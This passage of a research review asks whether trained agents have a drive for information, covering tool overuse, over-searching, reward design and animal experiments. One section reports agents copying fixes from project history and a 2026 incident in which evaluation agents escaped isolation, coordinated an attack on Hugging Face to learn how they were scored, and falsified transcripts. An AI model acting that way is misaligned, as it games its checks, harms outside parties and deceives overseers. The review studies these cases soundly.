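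This is the "noisy TV" problem, which *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on curiosity. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2018) tested it by adding a TV to a maze. The agent received a bonus for prediction errors, and the TV changed channels at random when the agent took an action. The TV drastically slowed learning, but in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

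*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains the mechanism in terms of the value of information. Watching the TV does not increase that value, but the agent keeps receiving the bonus because its prediction error never falls. An agent trained only on task reward gets no reward from the noise. In Duan and colleagues' maze, it would lose 0.04 for each step spent watching. It might still watch because of a poorly learned habit, but further training on the same reward would discourage this.

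One remedy is to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, so that the reward ends when there is nothing left to learn. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests such a reward in a grid where half the cells show 200 new random bits on every visit. With one of the curiosity rules from 1991, the average prediction error on the predictable half was still about 7.1 after 35,000 steps, close to the error of about 7.07 that even a perfect predictor would have on the random half.

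Another remedy is to reward the agent only for prediction errors about things it can affect. This fails if the agent has a remote control for the TV, because its actions then produce the noise.

### What counts as an unneeded search

Language-model agents can also search for too long even when they get no bonus for surprise. How often they do so depends on which searches count as unneeded.

*SMART* (2025) defines tool overuse as using external tools for a task the model could have completed from its own knowledge. Its overuse rate is the share of such questions on which the model calls at least one tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts a tool as unnecessary only if the model answers correctly in all ten tries without it. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) treats a problem as simple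 if the model solves it in at least four of eight tries. That threshold is low, because a model that is right 50% of the time alone and 90% of the time with a calculator has a good reason to use the calculator.

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a search redundant if the agent has already found sufficient evidence. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks at averages instead, and identifies over-searching where extra searches keep using more resources but no longer add correct responses.

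Whether an agent uses a result is a poorer measure. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that agents later used only 27% of the text that tools returned, and used no part of 36% of the outputs. However, an agent may read a whole file to find one line, or use a result to rule out a possibility and never mention it again.

### How often agents search too much

Zeng and colleagues gave 16 models a Python tool for school maths problems. On the simple problems, the models called the tool an average of 0.93 times per problem, and 14 of the 16 were less accurate with it than without it. The average loss was 6.8 percentage points for leading commercial models, 3.3 for models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, and 14.5 for other open models. The last figure is high mostly because of two Llama models; the four Qwen models in that group lost an average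 of only 2.5 points. The losses may be somewhat inflated, because a problem counted as simple only if the model had already done well on it without the tool.

Cheng and colleagues gave four small models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions, and measured how often the models made unneeded calls and how often they failed to make needed ones. The table shows each kind of mistake as a share of all questions.

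| Model | Arithmetic: unneeded call | Arithmetic: missing call | Factual: unneeded call | Factual: missing call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Between about a quarter and a half of all decisions were wrong, but the models did not consistently overuse or underuse tools. Qwen3-8B used the calculator far too often and the search tool slightly too little, while Qwen3-4B did the reverse.

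Xie and colleagues tested nine models on a set of questions, half of which had no answer. Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that decline came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average. When the researchers varied the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches while its costs kept rising.

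Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, tried to find when an agent could first have answered. At each step, they asked a copy of the agent for an answer, leaving the original undisturbed. In one example, the correct answer was available at step 8, but the agent did not answer until step 23. On the benchmark where they could check answers, four of the seven agents gained little accuracy after the first several steps. One tended to stop when it had the answer, and the other two kept improving as they searched.

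Soudani and colleagues also built a controller that tracks how much of the question the agent has covered and whether its searches still find new documents. It cut an average of 14 searches per question without lowering average accuracy, which suggests that many of the searches were unnecessary. Some searches after step 8 could still have been useful checks, because an agent that could give the right answer at that point may not have known it was right.

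An agent that keeps searching can even abandon a correct answer. *KnowGPO* (2026) describes a search agent that found the right answer, searched for four more turns and replaced it with a wrong one.

Other agents answer too soon. *MetaRAG* (2026) used a separate model to judge whether agents had enough evidence when they answered. By this measure, agents trained by a standard method had searched too little in 35.6% of cases. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote its report after one shallow pass, as soon as it had an explanation that looked defensible.

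### When searching is free during training

Most reinforcement learning for these agents rewards only a correct final answer. Tang and colleagues trained a search agent this way and found that, by step 50, it searched on almost every question. The share of redundant searches kept rising and approached 50%.

Zeng and colleagues saw a similar increase with a Python tool. During training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem on a competition maths set. They also report that models trained this way made 65% more calls on simple problems than other open models, but that comparison is weak because almost all of the difference comes from one model, ReTool-32B, which averaged 3.09 calls. The other three averaged 0.87, almost the same as the 0.86 for models without this training.

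They argue that this overuse is rational when calls are free. Let ΔP be how much a call raises the probability of a correct answer, R the reward for a correct answer, ΔC the extra cost of the call, and λ the weight that training gives to cost. A call is worthwhile if

ΔP × R > λ × ΔC

If training ignores cost, λ is 0 and any increase in accuracy justifies a call, even one in ten thousand.

The same condition predicts that tool calls will not increase if they don't improve accuracy. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images, and the model's tool use fell from about 0.63 calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that tool use in visual agents fell almost to zero while accuracy improved. A bonus for using tools kept calls high but raised accuracy only slightly. Training on correct answers therefore does not always make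 agents gather more information.

### When each call has a price

To test their explanation, Zeng and colleagues continued training with a penalty for tool calls. A correct answer earned 1 minus 0.05 per call, and a wrong answer earned −1 regardless of the number of calls. If a model would be right 80% of the time without the tool, a single call now raises its expected reward only if it increases that accuracy to just over 82%.

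On three maths tests, the 7-billion-parameter model went from an average of 5.1 calls per problem to 1.7, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 32-billion-parameter model made about 61% fewer calls and became slightly more accurate. Most of the calls were evidently unnecessary, but perhaps not all. On one set of competition problems, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, although the set is small enough that this could be chance.

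Penalties can also be too strong. When Tang and colleagues penalized every search beyond a fixed number, accuracy fell below that of the agent trained without a penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether. This resembles the two-arm bandit case, where an agent that can't yet use information learns not to look for it.

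Tang and colleagues' method introduces the search penalty only when accuracy stops improving, and applies it only to questions the agent answers correctly. If the model can usually answer a question without searching, the method penalises every search. Otherwise, it penalises only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. That minimum could come from a lucky guess, so the penalty may still discourage some useful checks. Even so, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 1.13 searches and 45.8% accuracy, compared with 1.47 searches and 41.2% for Search-R1, a widely used agent rewarded only for correct answers.

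*HiPRAG* (2025) rewards agents for skipping unnecessary searches and making necessary ones. The rate of over-searching fell from more than 27% in earlier work to 2.3%, but agents still failed to search when they needed to in 29.0% of cases.

### Searching until the deadline

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested more directly what makes agents stop. They gave each agent a search tool, up to eight actions, and a question that required two facts to answer. In some runs, every search returned a paragraph about an unrelated question. The agent's question was still unanswered, but it soon became clear that this source would not help.

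When the researchers asked a copy of each agent about its latest result, the copy called the failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents chose to answer at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

The original prompt left out the budget and the fact that an unanswered question would count as wrong, so continuing to search could have been reasonable. When Zhang and colleagues added both facts, the three smallest models still mostly answered on their last action. Doubling the budget moved their typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth without improving their success. If an agent stops because of its budget, a longer horizon should delay its answer in this way.

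Another comparison looked at agents at the same step, some of which had seen only useless results and some of which had also seen a useful one earlier. An agent that treats useless results as evidence against the source should answer more often when it has seen only useless ones. None of the four open models did so without extra prompting, and neither did Search-R1, despite its training. Claude Sonnet 5 partly did, answering 12 percentage points more often in a version of the comparison based on when the source failed.

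For a related problem, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) proves that an optimal agent stops searching and asks a person for help after a number of failures that depends on costs and timing. Zhang and colleagues imposed a similar rule by forcing agents to answer after five useless results in a row. Average success across conditions, including those where sources worked or recovered, rose by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

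Stating a penalty in the prompt was less effective. The researchers told the agents that each call carried a penalty of 0.05 and a correct answer was worth 1, but the smallest models, including Qwen2.5-7B, still waited until the deadline. When Zeng and colleagues included a penalty of 0.05 in the training reward, a version of Qwen2.5-7B learned to make two-thirds fewer calls. The tools and tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that telling a model about a penalty does not have the same effect as training it with one.

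### Missing costs, poor self-knowledge or a wish for information

Much of the excess can be explained by training that doesn't penalize calls. Agents made more calls when calls improved accuracy and carried no penalty, and fewer when training penalized them. But this cannot easily explain calls that make an agent less accurate, since training on correct answers should discourage those even without a penalty.

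Models may make some unnecessary tool calls because they misjudge what they can do without tools. Zeng and colleagues estimated each model's ability without tools from 1,024 tries per problem. Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it almost always solved without them. They then trained models to prefer correct attempts with few calls to attempts with many, which cut ReTool-32B's calls by 82.8% and slightly raised its accuracy. They present this training as a way to correct the models' self-knowledge, but it also directly teaches the models to make fewer calls, so the result does not show that poor self-knowledge caused the extra calls.

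Some models also fail to act on their own assessments. Cheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it represented a problem as needing a tool. Most mistakes occurred because the model's action didn't match that internal signal. Zhang and colleagues' agents similarly kept querying a source after judging its results useless.

A wish for information is a less convincing explanation. It would not predict that the same model overuses one tool and underuses another, or that it keeps returning to a source it has judged useless. Soudani and colleagues also found that agents increasingly retrieved documents they had already seen. An agent that wants information should prefer new documents, although it might not know how to find them.

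The effect of penalizing calls during training does not rule out a drive to seek information for its own sake, because the penalty could suppress such a drive as well as a mere habit. Searching without a penalty does not demonstrate the drive either, because the agent gives up nothing by searching.

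## What coding and research agents look up before they act

A coding agent repairing software can search the project's files, open them, run the program to see it fail, and run the tests. A research agent can query a search engine, open the pages it finds, compare sources, or try a small calculation. People have written a great deal about doing these things, so an agent that investigates before it acts may have learned to do so from human text. It may also be following its instructions, or have learned the behavior from reward.

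### One bug, step by step

Suppose a user reports that an online shop charges tax twice on discounted orders. A coding agent might take these steps:

| Step | Changes what the agent knows | Changes the shop's code |
|---|---|---|
| Search the project for "tax" | Yes | No |
| Open the checkout and discount files | Yes | No |
| Run a short script that places a discounted order for $100 at 10% tax, and get a total of $121 | Yes | No |
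| Delete the second tax calculation | No | Yes |
| Run the script again and get $110 | Yes | No |
| Run the project's tests | Yes | No |
| Reread the edited file | Yes | No |

The script is a small experiment. If the first total had been $110, the agent would have learned that it had misunderstood the report or that the fault was somewhere else.

Only the deletion can fix the bug. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, trained coding agents on tasks of this kind with a single reward at the end:

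r = V(final state of the project), which is 1 if the repair passes the tests and 0 otherwise

An agent that guessed the right edit immediately would get the same reward as one that took all seven steps. Looking around before the edit increases the expected reward only if it makes the right edit more likely, and checking afterwards increases it only if the agent would correct a mistake it found.

### How a final pass or fail reinforces a look-up

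Du and colleagues' training algorithm has the agent attempt each task eight times and compares the results. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets a score called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes everything the agent wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. This includes commands that only opened a file.

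Suppose the agent runs the script before editing in four of its eight attempts, and three of those four pass. Of the four attempts without the script, one passes. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each pass has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. The advantages add up to 2 for the attempts with the script and −2 for those without it. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to run the script first, even though doing so earns no reward by itself.

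An attempt can also pass after the agent opened an irrelevant file, and training then makes opening that file more likely. Over many attempts these accidental effects tend to cancel out, and training favours looking when looking raises the chance of success. Even a tiny increase is enough because looking carries no penalty here, as with the tool calls that Zeng and colleagues studied.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. An agent can therefore learn to investigate only from tasks it sometimes solves. Du and colleagues selected training tasks that another model had solved one to three times in four tries. When they trained on a random sample from the unfiltered pool instead, the agent did not improve. The other model had never solved 72.7% of the tasks in that pool.

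### More reading, but few experiments

A language model needs software, called a scaffold or harness, to supply its instructions and tools and manage its history. Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately in each of three scaffolds. The table shows how training changed the agent in one of them, OpenHands SDK.

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Different files examined before the first edit | 3.5 | 6.9 |
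| Attempts that reproduced the failure first | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Attempts that reread a file after changing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Turns per attempt | 46.6 | 83.1 |

The baseline is the same model in the same scaffold, so earlier training and instructions alone cannot explain the increases. However, the attempts also became much longer, which gave the agent more chances to reread a file. The number of files examined before the first edit is better evidence of investigation, and it roughly doubled, but the agent still seldom reproduced the bug before trying to fix it.

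The extra reading probably helped. On a fixed set of 500 test problems, the share of attempts that edited the wrong file fell from 6.4% to 3.0%. But the share that used up their budget repeating themselves without progress rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. Du and colleagues trained only one agent in each scaffold, so some of these changes could be specific to that run.

*SWE-Master* (2026) also reports that the number of turns rose with reward during training, and suggests that the agent was exploring and checking its work more thoroughly. The number of turns alone can't confirm this, because an agent that made more failed edits would also take more turns.

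Designers can also penalize long investigations. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for passing tests, minus a penalty that grows once the agent exceeds a set number of steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes verified task completion as the sole reward for DeepSWE, another coding agent, so it had no such penalty.

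Some reward-based training on software problems doesn't require the model to look anything up. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) gave a model the full contents of the files it had to change, along with some related files. The reward measured how closely the model's fix resembled the one the developers adopted. The model learned to reason about where the fault was, but never had to decide which file to open.

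Wei and colleagues tested the model on new problems with a fixed procedure that prompted it to choose files and write tests that reproduced the bug. The model could do these steps without having trained on them, and it solved 41.0% of the problems. Because the procedure prescribed the steps, the result is not evidence that the model learned from reward to take them.

### More searching for answers

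Research agents also learn to look things up more often. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine over Wikipedia, rewarding them only when the final answer exactly matched the correct one. One 7-billion-parameter model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, gave shorter responses over the first 100 training steps as it dropped filler words. Its responses then became longer as it searched more often and its reward rose.

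The table compares the trained model's average accuracy on seven sets of questions with that of other versions of the same model.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward training with search | 43.1% |
| Retrieved passages supplied automatically | 30.4% |
| Reward training without search | 27.6% |
| Supervised training without search | 20.7% |

These comparisons show that learning to search was useful, but they don't show that reward alone produced the searching, because the prompt had already told the model that it could call a search engine if it lacked some knowledge, as many times as it wanted.

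In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model on the live web. Its reward was the overlap between its answer and the correct one, with a penalty for breaking the required format. The average number of tool calls rose during training for both easy and hard questions. After 34 training steps, it had levelled off for all questions except those that required four linked facts, where it was still rising.

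Before training, Zheng and colleagues removed every question that the original model had answered correctly without searching at least once in ten tries. This stopped the model from relying on memorised answers, but it also meant that searching was nearly always worthwhile during training, so the model had little opportunity to learn when a search was unnecessary.

Zheng and colleagues also describe an agent that found the right answer with its first tool call and then kept checking it. They present this as one of several behaviours that emerged from reinforcement learning, along with planning, changing course after a poor result, and admitting when it had not found an answer. They support this with a handful of examples and do not count how often the original model did the same.

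Declining to answer earned the agent about zero reward, no more than a wrong answer, while a guess might have earned something. Since the reward gave the agent no reason to admit failure, the model probably learned to do so in earlier training.

Look-ups do not always increase steadily during training. *SciLENS* (2026) trains an agent to research scientific questions, and the agent's average number of tool calls started at about 48, dipped, and then rose to nearly 58. The reward combined several measures, so the reward for the final answer may not be the only cause of the increase.

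### What demonstrations contribute

Developers often train a model on demonstrations of tool use before starting reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) compares agents trained this way with agents that skipped the demonstrations. The agents answered questions about images and could search the web for matching pictures. The table shows how often they used image search on three sets of questions, and their average number of reasoning rounds during training.

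| Training | MMS | BC-VL | FVQA | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, step 10 | 59.1% | 33.0% | 74.0% | 3.4 |
| No demonstrations, step 100 | 84.2% | 74.0% | 93.0% | 4.2 |
| Demonstrations first, step 10 | 61.4% | 47.0% | 68.0% | 5.6 |
| Demonstrations first, step 100 | 66.1% | 60.0% | 74.0% | 5.4 |

The demonstrations seem to have set how long the agents searched, and that length barely changed afterward. Agents trained without demonstrations came to use image search much more during reinforcement learning, and by step 100 they used it more often than agents trained with them. They already used it often at step 10, so the habit probably came partly from the original model and its instructions.

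Training with reward may be less effective without demonstrations when the questions are hard. *InfoAgent* (2025) reports that an agent trained without them made fewer tool calls, repeated more of its queries and improved less than one trained with them, which learned to vary its queries. But Jin and colleagues' agent and the one in *ReSearch* (2025) both learned to search without demonstrations. The difficulty of the questions could explain the difference, because an agent that almost never succeeds has few rewarded attempts to learn from.

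The number of tool calls in the demonstrations also substantially affected the behaviour of *InfoAgent*'s agent. *PRIOR* (2026) uses a good design for measuring how long such an effect lasts, varying the number of calls in the demonstrations while keeping the later reward training the same.

Reinforcement learning does not generally train tool use better than imitation does. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, compared the two methods on models of six sizes. When the training and test data came from the same source, imitation gave the best results in 15 of 18 settings. When the sources differed, reinforcement learning won slightly more often, but its average lead was under one point. The study measured how well the models called tools, not how much they chose to investigate.

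### What instructions and scaffolds contribute

The scaffold affects how much investigation grows under the same reward. Du and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same tasks with two scaffolds. The average length of an attempt rose from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens with OpenHands SDK, but only from about 41,000 to 51,000 with Claude Code.

Instructions can also add checks that a model no longer needs. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is better than earlier models at checking its own work. The company advises developers to remove verification instructions written for earlier models, because these make Opus 5 check too much. If this is right, an observer who counted the checks could mistake the effect of an old prompt for a tendency of the model.

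### Changing whether the search engine is useful

The best evidence about reward comes from an experiment that changed how useful the search results were. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that trained with different search engines over the same collection of Wikipedia text:

| Search engine in training | What happened to searching |
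|---|---|
| Returned random passages | The agent quickly learned to avoid it |
| BM25, which matches keywords | The agent gradually searched more |
| E5, a stronger engine | The agent settled on a moderate number of searches |

Human text and instructions may have made the agents willing to search at first, but the agents lost the habit when searching did not help. The random passages were still new to them, so a strong preference for novelty should have kept them searching. The passages may also have distracted the agents and made their answers worse, in which case training would have discouraged searching, not merely stopped encouraging it.

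This result seems to conflict with Zhang, Wan and colleagues' finding that agents, including Search-R1, kept querying a source that returned only useless results. The difference is probably when the source failed. An agent that trains with a useless search engine can learn over many questions that searching doesn't help. Search-R1 trained with a useful one and encountered the failing source only after training, when its weights were fixed. It had learned in the outer loop that searching usually helps, but it had not learned to notice within a single question that searching had stopped helping.

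Another control would train an agent the same way but assign rewards at random. If its look-ups still increased, the cause would be something about the training procedure other than the usefulness of the information.

### How current models investigate

Evidence about commercial models is weaker because outsiders can rarely compare two versions that differ only in their training. Company reports also tend to cover results more than how models gather information. For example, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes gains in coding and long research tasks, but a model can solve more problems without looking up more information.

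The *Claude Code EAP Report*, an independent comparison, found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to act first and then adjust, while Opus 4.6 tended to investigate first and then make changes in bursts. The report calls this a hypothesis because its design could not separate the models' effects from those of other differences between the sessions.

Claude Code shifted from researching first to editing first in early 2026, according to an analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, which TechRadar covered in *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. Rentier Digital reports that in her 6,852 sessions, the number of files Claude read before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0.

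According to Agarwal's *Claude Code Got 67% Dumber*, Anthropic acknowledged two changes to how much the model reasoned by default. In February it introduced a mechanism that adjusts the amount of thinking, and in March it lowered the default level from high to medium. Laurenzo's records cannot establish what reduced the reading, because they come from one team, whose work may also have changed. But the records make it plausible that a setting can reduce reading about as much as Du and colleagues' training increased it.

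Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, finds that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Choosing which files to open is mostly a decision about how to do the task, but it still depends on what the person asked for.

### Looking beyond the task

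Rewarding an agent for its final result can also reinforce searches for information that its designers did not want it to find. Before Du and colleagues added safeguards, their agents read the project's history, which can contain the solution, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%, and downloaded the official fix at a rate of 1.9%.

Developers often read a project's history for good reasons, so an agent that does the same isn't necessarily trying to cheat. But when the reward is based only on the tests, an agent that copied the answer earns the same reward as one that understood the bug. Du and colleagues therefore hid the history while the agent worked and restricted its internet access.

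A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated with one another, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly motivated by finding out how the evaluation scored them, more than by stealing the answers.

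The evidence for this judgement comes from over 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, which show what they asked one another to find out, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. An agent's stated reason for an action may not be the real cause, so the stated reason is stronger evidence when the agent's messages and later actions are consistent with it.

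The agents' situation also fits it. Because of an error in the evaluation, many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They could already produce the expected answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. More answers would therefore have been of little use, but knowing how the scorer worked might have helped them pass.

METR's evidence also has limits. Its investigators relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the transcripts, and describe those systems as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, although all the falsification it saw was small in scale.

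If METR is right about the motive, the search can be explained without a drive for information, because learning about the scorer could help an agent get a passing score and so earn the task's reward. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up the check the agents were worried about, so the information was less useful than they thought. That mistake doesn't rule out the motive, since an agent can seek information for the sake of a score even when it misjudges how useful the information will be.

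Some agents risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the group, which fits this explanation less neatly. Some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Their willingness to help still needs explaining, but a tendency to raise the whole group's scores would explain it at least as well as a drive for information.

It is harder to tell from the records where this behaviour came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. To answer that, investigators would need the agents' training history as well as a record of what the agents did in July.

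## What would count as a drive for information

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went to great lengths to learn about a scorer, but they expected to use what they learned. An agent with a drive for information, rather than just a policy of gathering it when useful, would also seek information it had no use for. Researchers use the word "drive" in at least three senses, and a trained network would have to meet different requirements for each.

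### Three senses of the word

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) uses "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argues that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, because doing so helps with almost any goal. In this sense, a network has a drive for information if it gathers information under many kinds of training and stops only when designers counteract the tendency, for example by penalizing each search. This counts as a drive even if the network gathers information only as a means to something else.

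The tool calls that became more frequent without a penalty and less frequent with one fit this description. But most of Norman and Clune's RL² agents took a guaranteed reward when exploring would have earned them more, and some visual agents almost stopped using their tools as the agents became more accurate. These cases don't refute Omohundro's claim, which concerns "sufficiently advanced" systems, but they do show that the tendency isn't automatic in current networks.

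Psychologists usually think of a drive for information as a motivational state. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Daniel Berlyne described curiosity as a drive set off by novelty, surprise, complexity or incongruity. In his account, these raise a person's arousal, and when it gets too high the person looks for information to lower it. Curiosity in this sense resembles hunger, which grows, makes an animal look for food, and subsides once the animal has eaten.

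To have a drive for information, a network would need an internal state that behaves in the same way. That state would have to rise for unimportant questions too, and raising it artificially should make the agent search more. A state that only rises and falls would not be enough, because the value of gathering information also rises and falls in a Bayes-optimal agent. Cheng and colleagues found an internal signal that indicated whether a problem needed a tool, but the models often acted against it, so it looks more like an assessment than a motive.

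In the third sense, the agent values information for its own sake and chooses as if knowing something were itself a reward. One simple way to write this is that it maximises

E[R] + βI

where R is the task return, I is the expected reduction in uncertainty in bits, and β is the amount of reward the agent would give up for one bit. An agent that cares only about task reward has a β of zero. With a positive β, the agent makes a useless observation whenever βI is greater than the cost. Researchers could therefore estimate β by raising the price until the agent stops looking.

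### Animals that pay for news they cannot use

The best evidence for the third sense comes from animals. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) trained two macaque monkeys to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A cue then appeared, and a few seconds later the monkey got a big or a small drink of water. Both sizes were equally likely whichever target the monkey chose. The cue's shape revealed the size of the drink after one colour but was random after the other.

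One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other close to 100%. They might have used the information to prepare for the water, for instance by tensing their cheeks to swish it around. To check this, the researchers added a second cue that always revealed the amount of water well before it arrived. The monkeys still preferred the colour that led to the information immediately, and when the two colours' meanings were swapped, the monkeys switched their choice.

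Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded from 47 neurons that they presumed to release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. These neurons typically fire more when a reward, or a sign of one, is better than expected. Many of them also responded more to the target that led to information. The response was stronger in the monkey with the stronger preference and, in the other monkey, on days when its preference was stronger. This suggests that the brain system that assigns value to water also assigns value to information about it.

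The monkeys gave up no water for information, but mice did in an experiment that Thau (2026) describes in *Wouldn't you like to know?*. Thirsty mice chose between two ports with equal chances of water. At one port, an odour revealed whether water was coming. The mice chose that port 78% of the time, and still preferred it when it gave less water, as long as the shortfall was only 4 to 6 microlitres.

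Pigeons give up much more. In one experiment, eight hungry pigeons could choose an option that led to food 20% of the time or one that led to food 50% of the time. After they chose the 20% option, one of two colours appeared for ten seconds and signalled whether food would follow. The colours after the 50% option revealed nothing. By the twelfth session, the pigeons chose the 20% option 96.9% of the time, giving up 60% of the food they could have had. When the researchers later made the colours after the 20% option uninformative as well, the pigeons chose it only 12.2% of the time.

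### Explanations without a love of information

The amount of information in the signals explains the pigeons' choices poorly, even though those choices look like an extreme case of giving up food for information. A signal about food that comes 20% of the time removes about 0.72 bits of uncertainty, while a signal about food that comes half the time removes a full bit, so a bird that values information should prefer the second signal. In an earlier experiment, pigeons chose between a signalled 50% chance of food and an unsignalled 75% chance. Choosing the signalled option meant giving up less food than the other birds did (0.25 of a feed per choice, compared with 0.3) and getting more information, yet these pigeons chose it only 69% of the time.

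Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, found that pigeons still strongly preferred signalled food when the good signal appeared on only 12.5% of trials and so removed just 0.54 bits of uncertainty.

Perhaps pigeons are drawn to good news and pay little attention to bad news. After the 20% option, the good colour raises the chance of food by 80 percentage points and the bad colour lowers it by 20. Weighted by how often each appears, the two changes cancel out:

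0.2 × 80 = 0.8 × 20 = 16

A bird that ignored the bad colour completely would overrate the option by 16 percentage points, treating it as a 36% chance of food. That is still worse than 50%, so some further distortion is needed. Smith and colleagues tested a plausible one, which is that pigeons may compare how reliably the signals predict food, largely regardless of how often they appear. Pigeons would then prefer a colour that always means food to one that means food half the time.

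Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) review other explanations in *To know or not to know?* An animal might enjoy looking forward to a reward it knows is coming. *The value of what's to come* uses brain scans to link this pleasure of anticipation to people's liking for advance information. Preparing for the reward could also help, though hardly enough to make up for losing most of the food. The preference may also come from a habit that is useful in the wild. A starling that learns there is no food in one place can search elsewhere, but in the laboratory it has to wait out the delay. A trained network could likewise keep looking for information in a test where doing so no longer helps.

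No one explanation fits every species. Rats preferred the informative option even without a distinct signal for food, so the appeal of good news does not easily explain their preference. Goldfish showed no preference, although they had learned how the task worked. Ajuwon and colleagues consider the evidence for human-like curiosity most convincing in macaques, but Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say their macaque study does not determine why the monkeys valued the information.

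### Criteria for a trained agent

Any single sign of a drive could have a simpler cause, so a convincing case would need several of them together:

- The agent pays for information with reward it could have had. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' network did this by pulling the informative arm, but the information more than repaid the loss.
- It seeks information under rewards it never trained on. Ajuwon and colleagues suggest a similar standard for animals, which should want to know about more than their next meal.
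- It persists when the information is useless, even after it has had a chance to learn this.
- It finds varied means to the same knowledge. If someone locks the room with the lamp, the agent asks a person who has seen it or checks a record. A habit of walking around a screen would not produce these substitutes.
- Information competes with the agent's other aims. The agent does worse at them overall because it looks, and it looks less as the stakes rise.

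The third criterion best distinguishes a drive from a conditional policy. The others help show that the agent is seeking information rather than repeating a movement that once earned reward.

Amayuelas and colleagues set different conditions for calling a language-model agent curious. The agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions because it expects them to improve its predictions, and keep the improvement beyond its context window. For open-ended work, they also require the agent to choose what to investigate.

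These conditions concern how an agent works inside, so applying them can lead to a different conclusion than measuring how much reward it will give up for information. A recurrent network that starts each trial with a blank memory would fail the condition about keeping what it learns, even if it gave up half its reward to open useless boxes. For systems whose workings are hidden, Amayuelas and colleagues recommend concluding that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which leaves open whether it is present. The same caution applies when nobody has run the relevant tests of behaviour.

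### Hard cases

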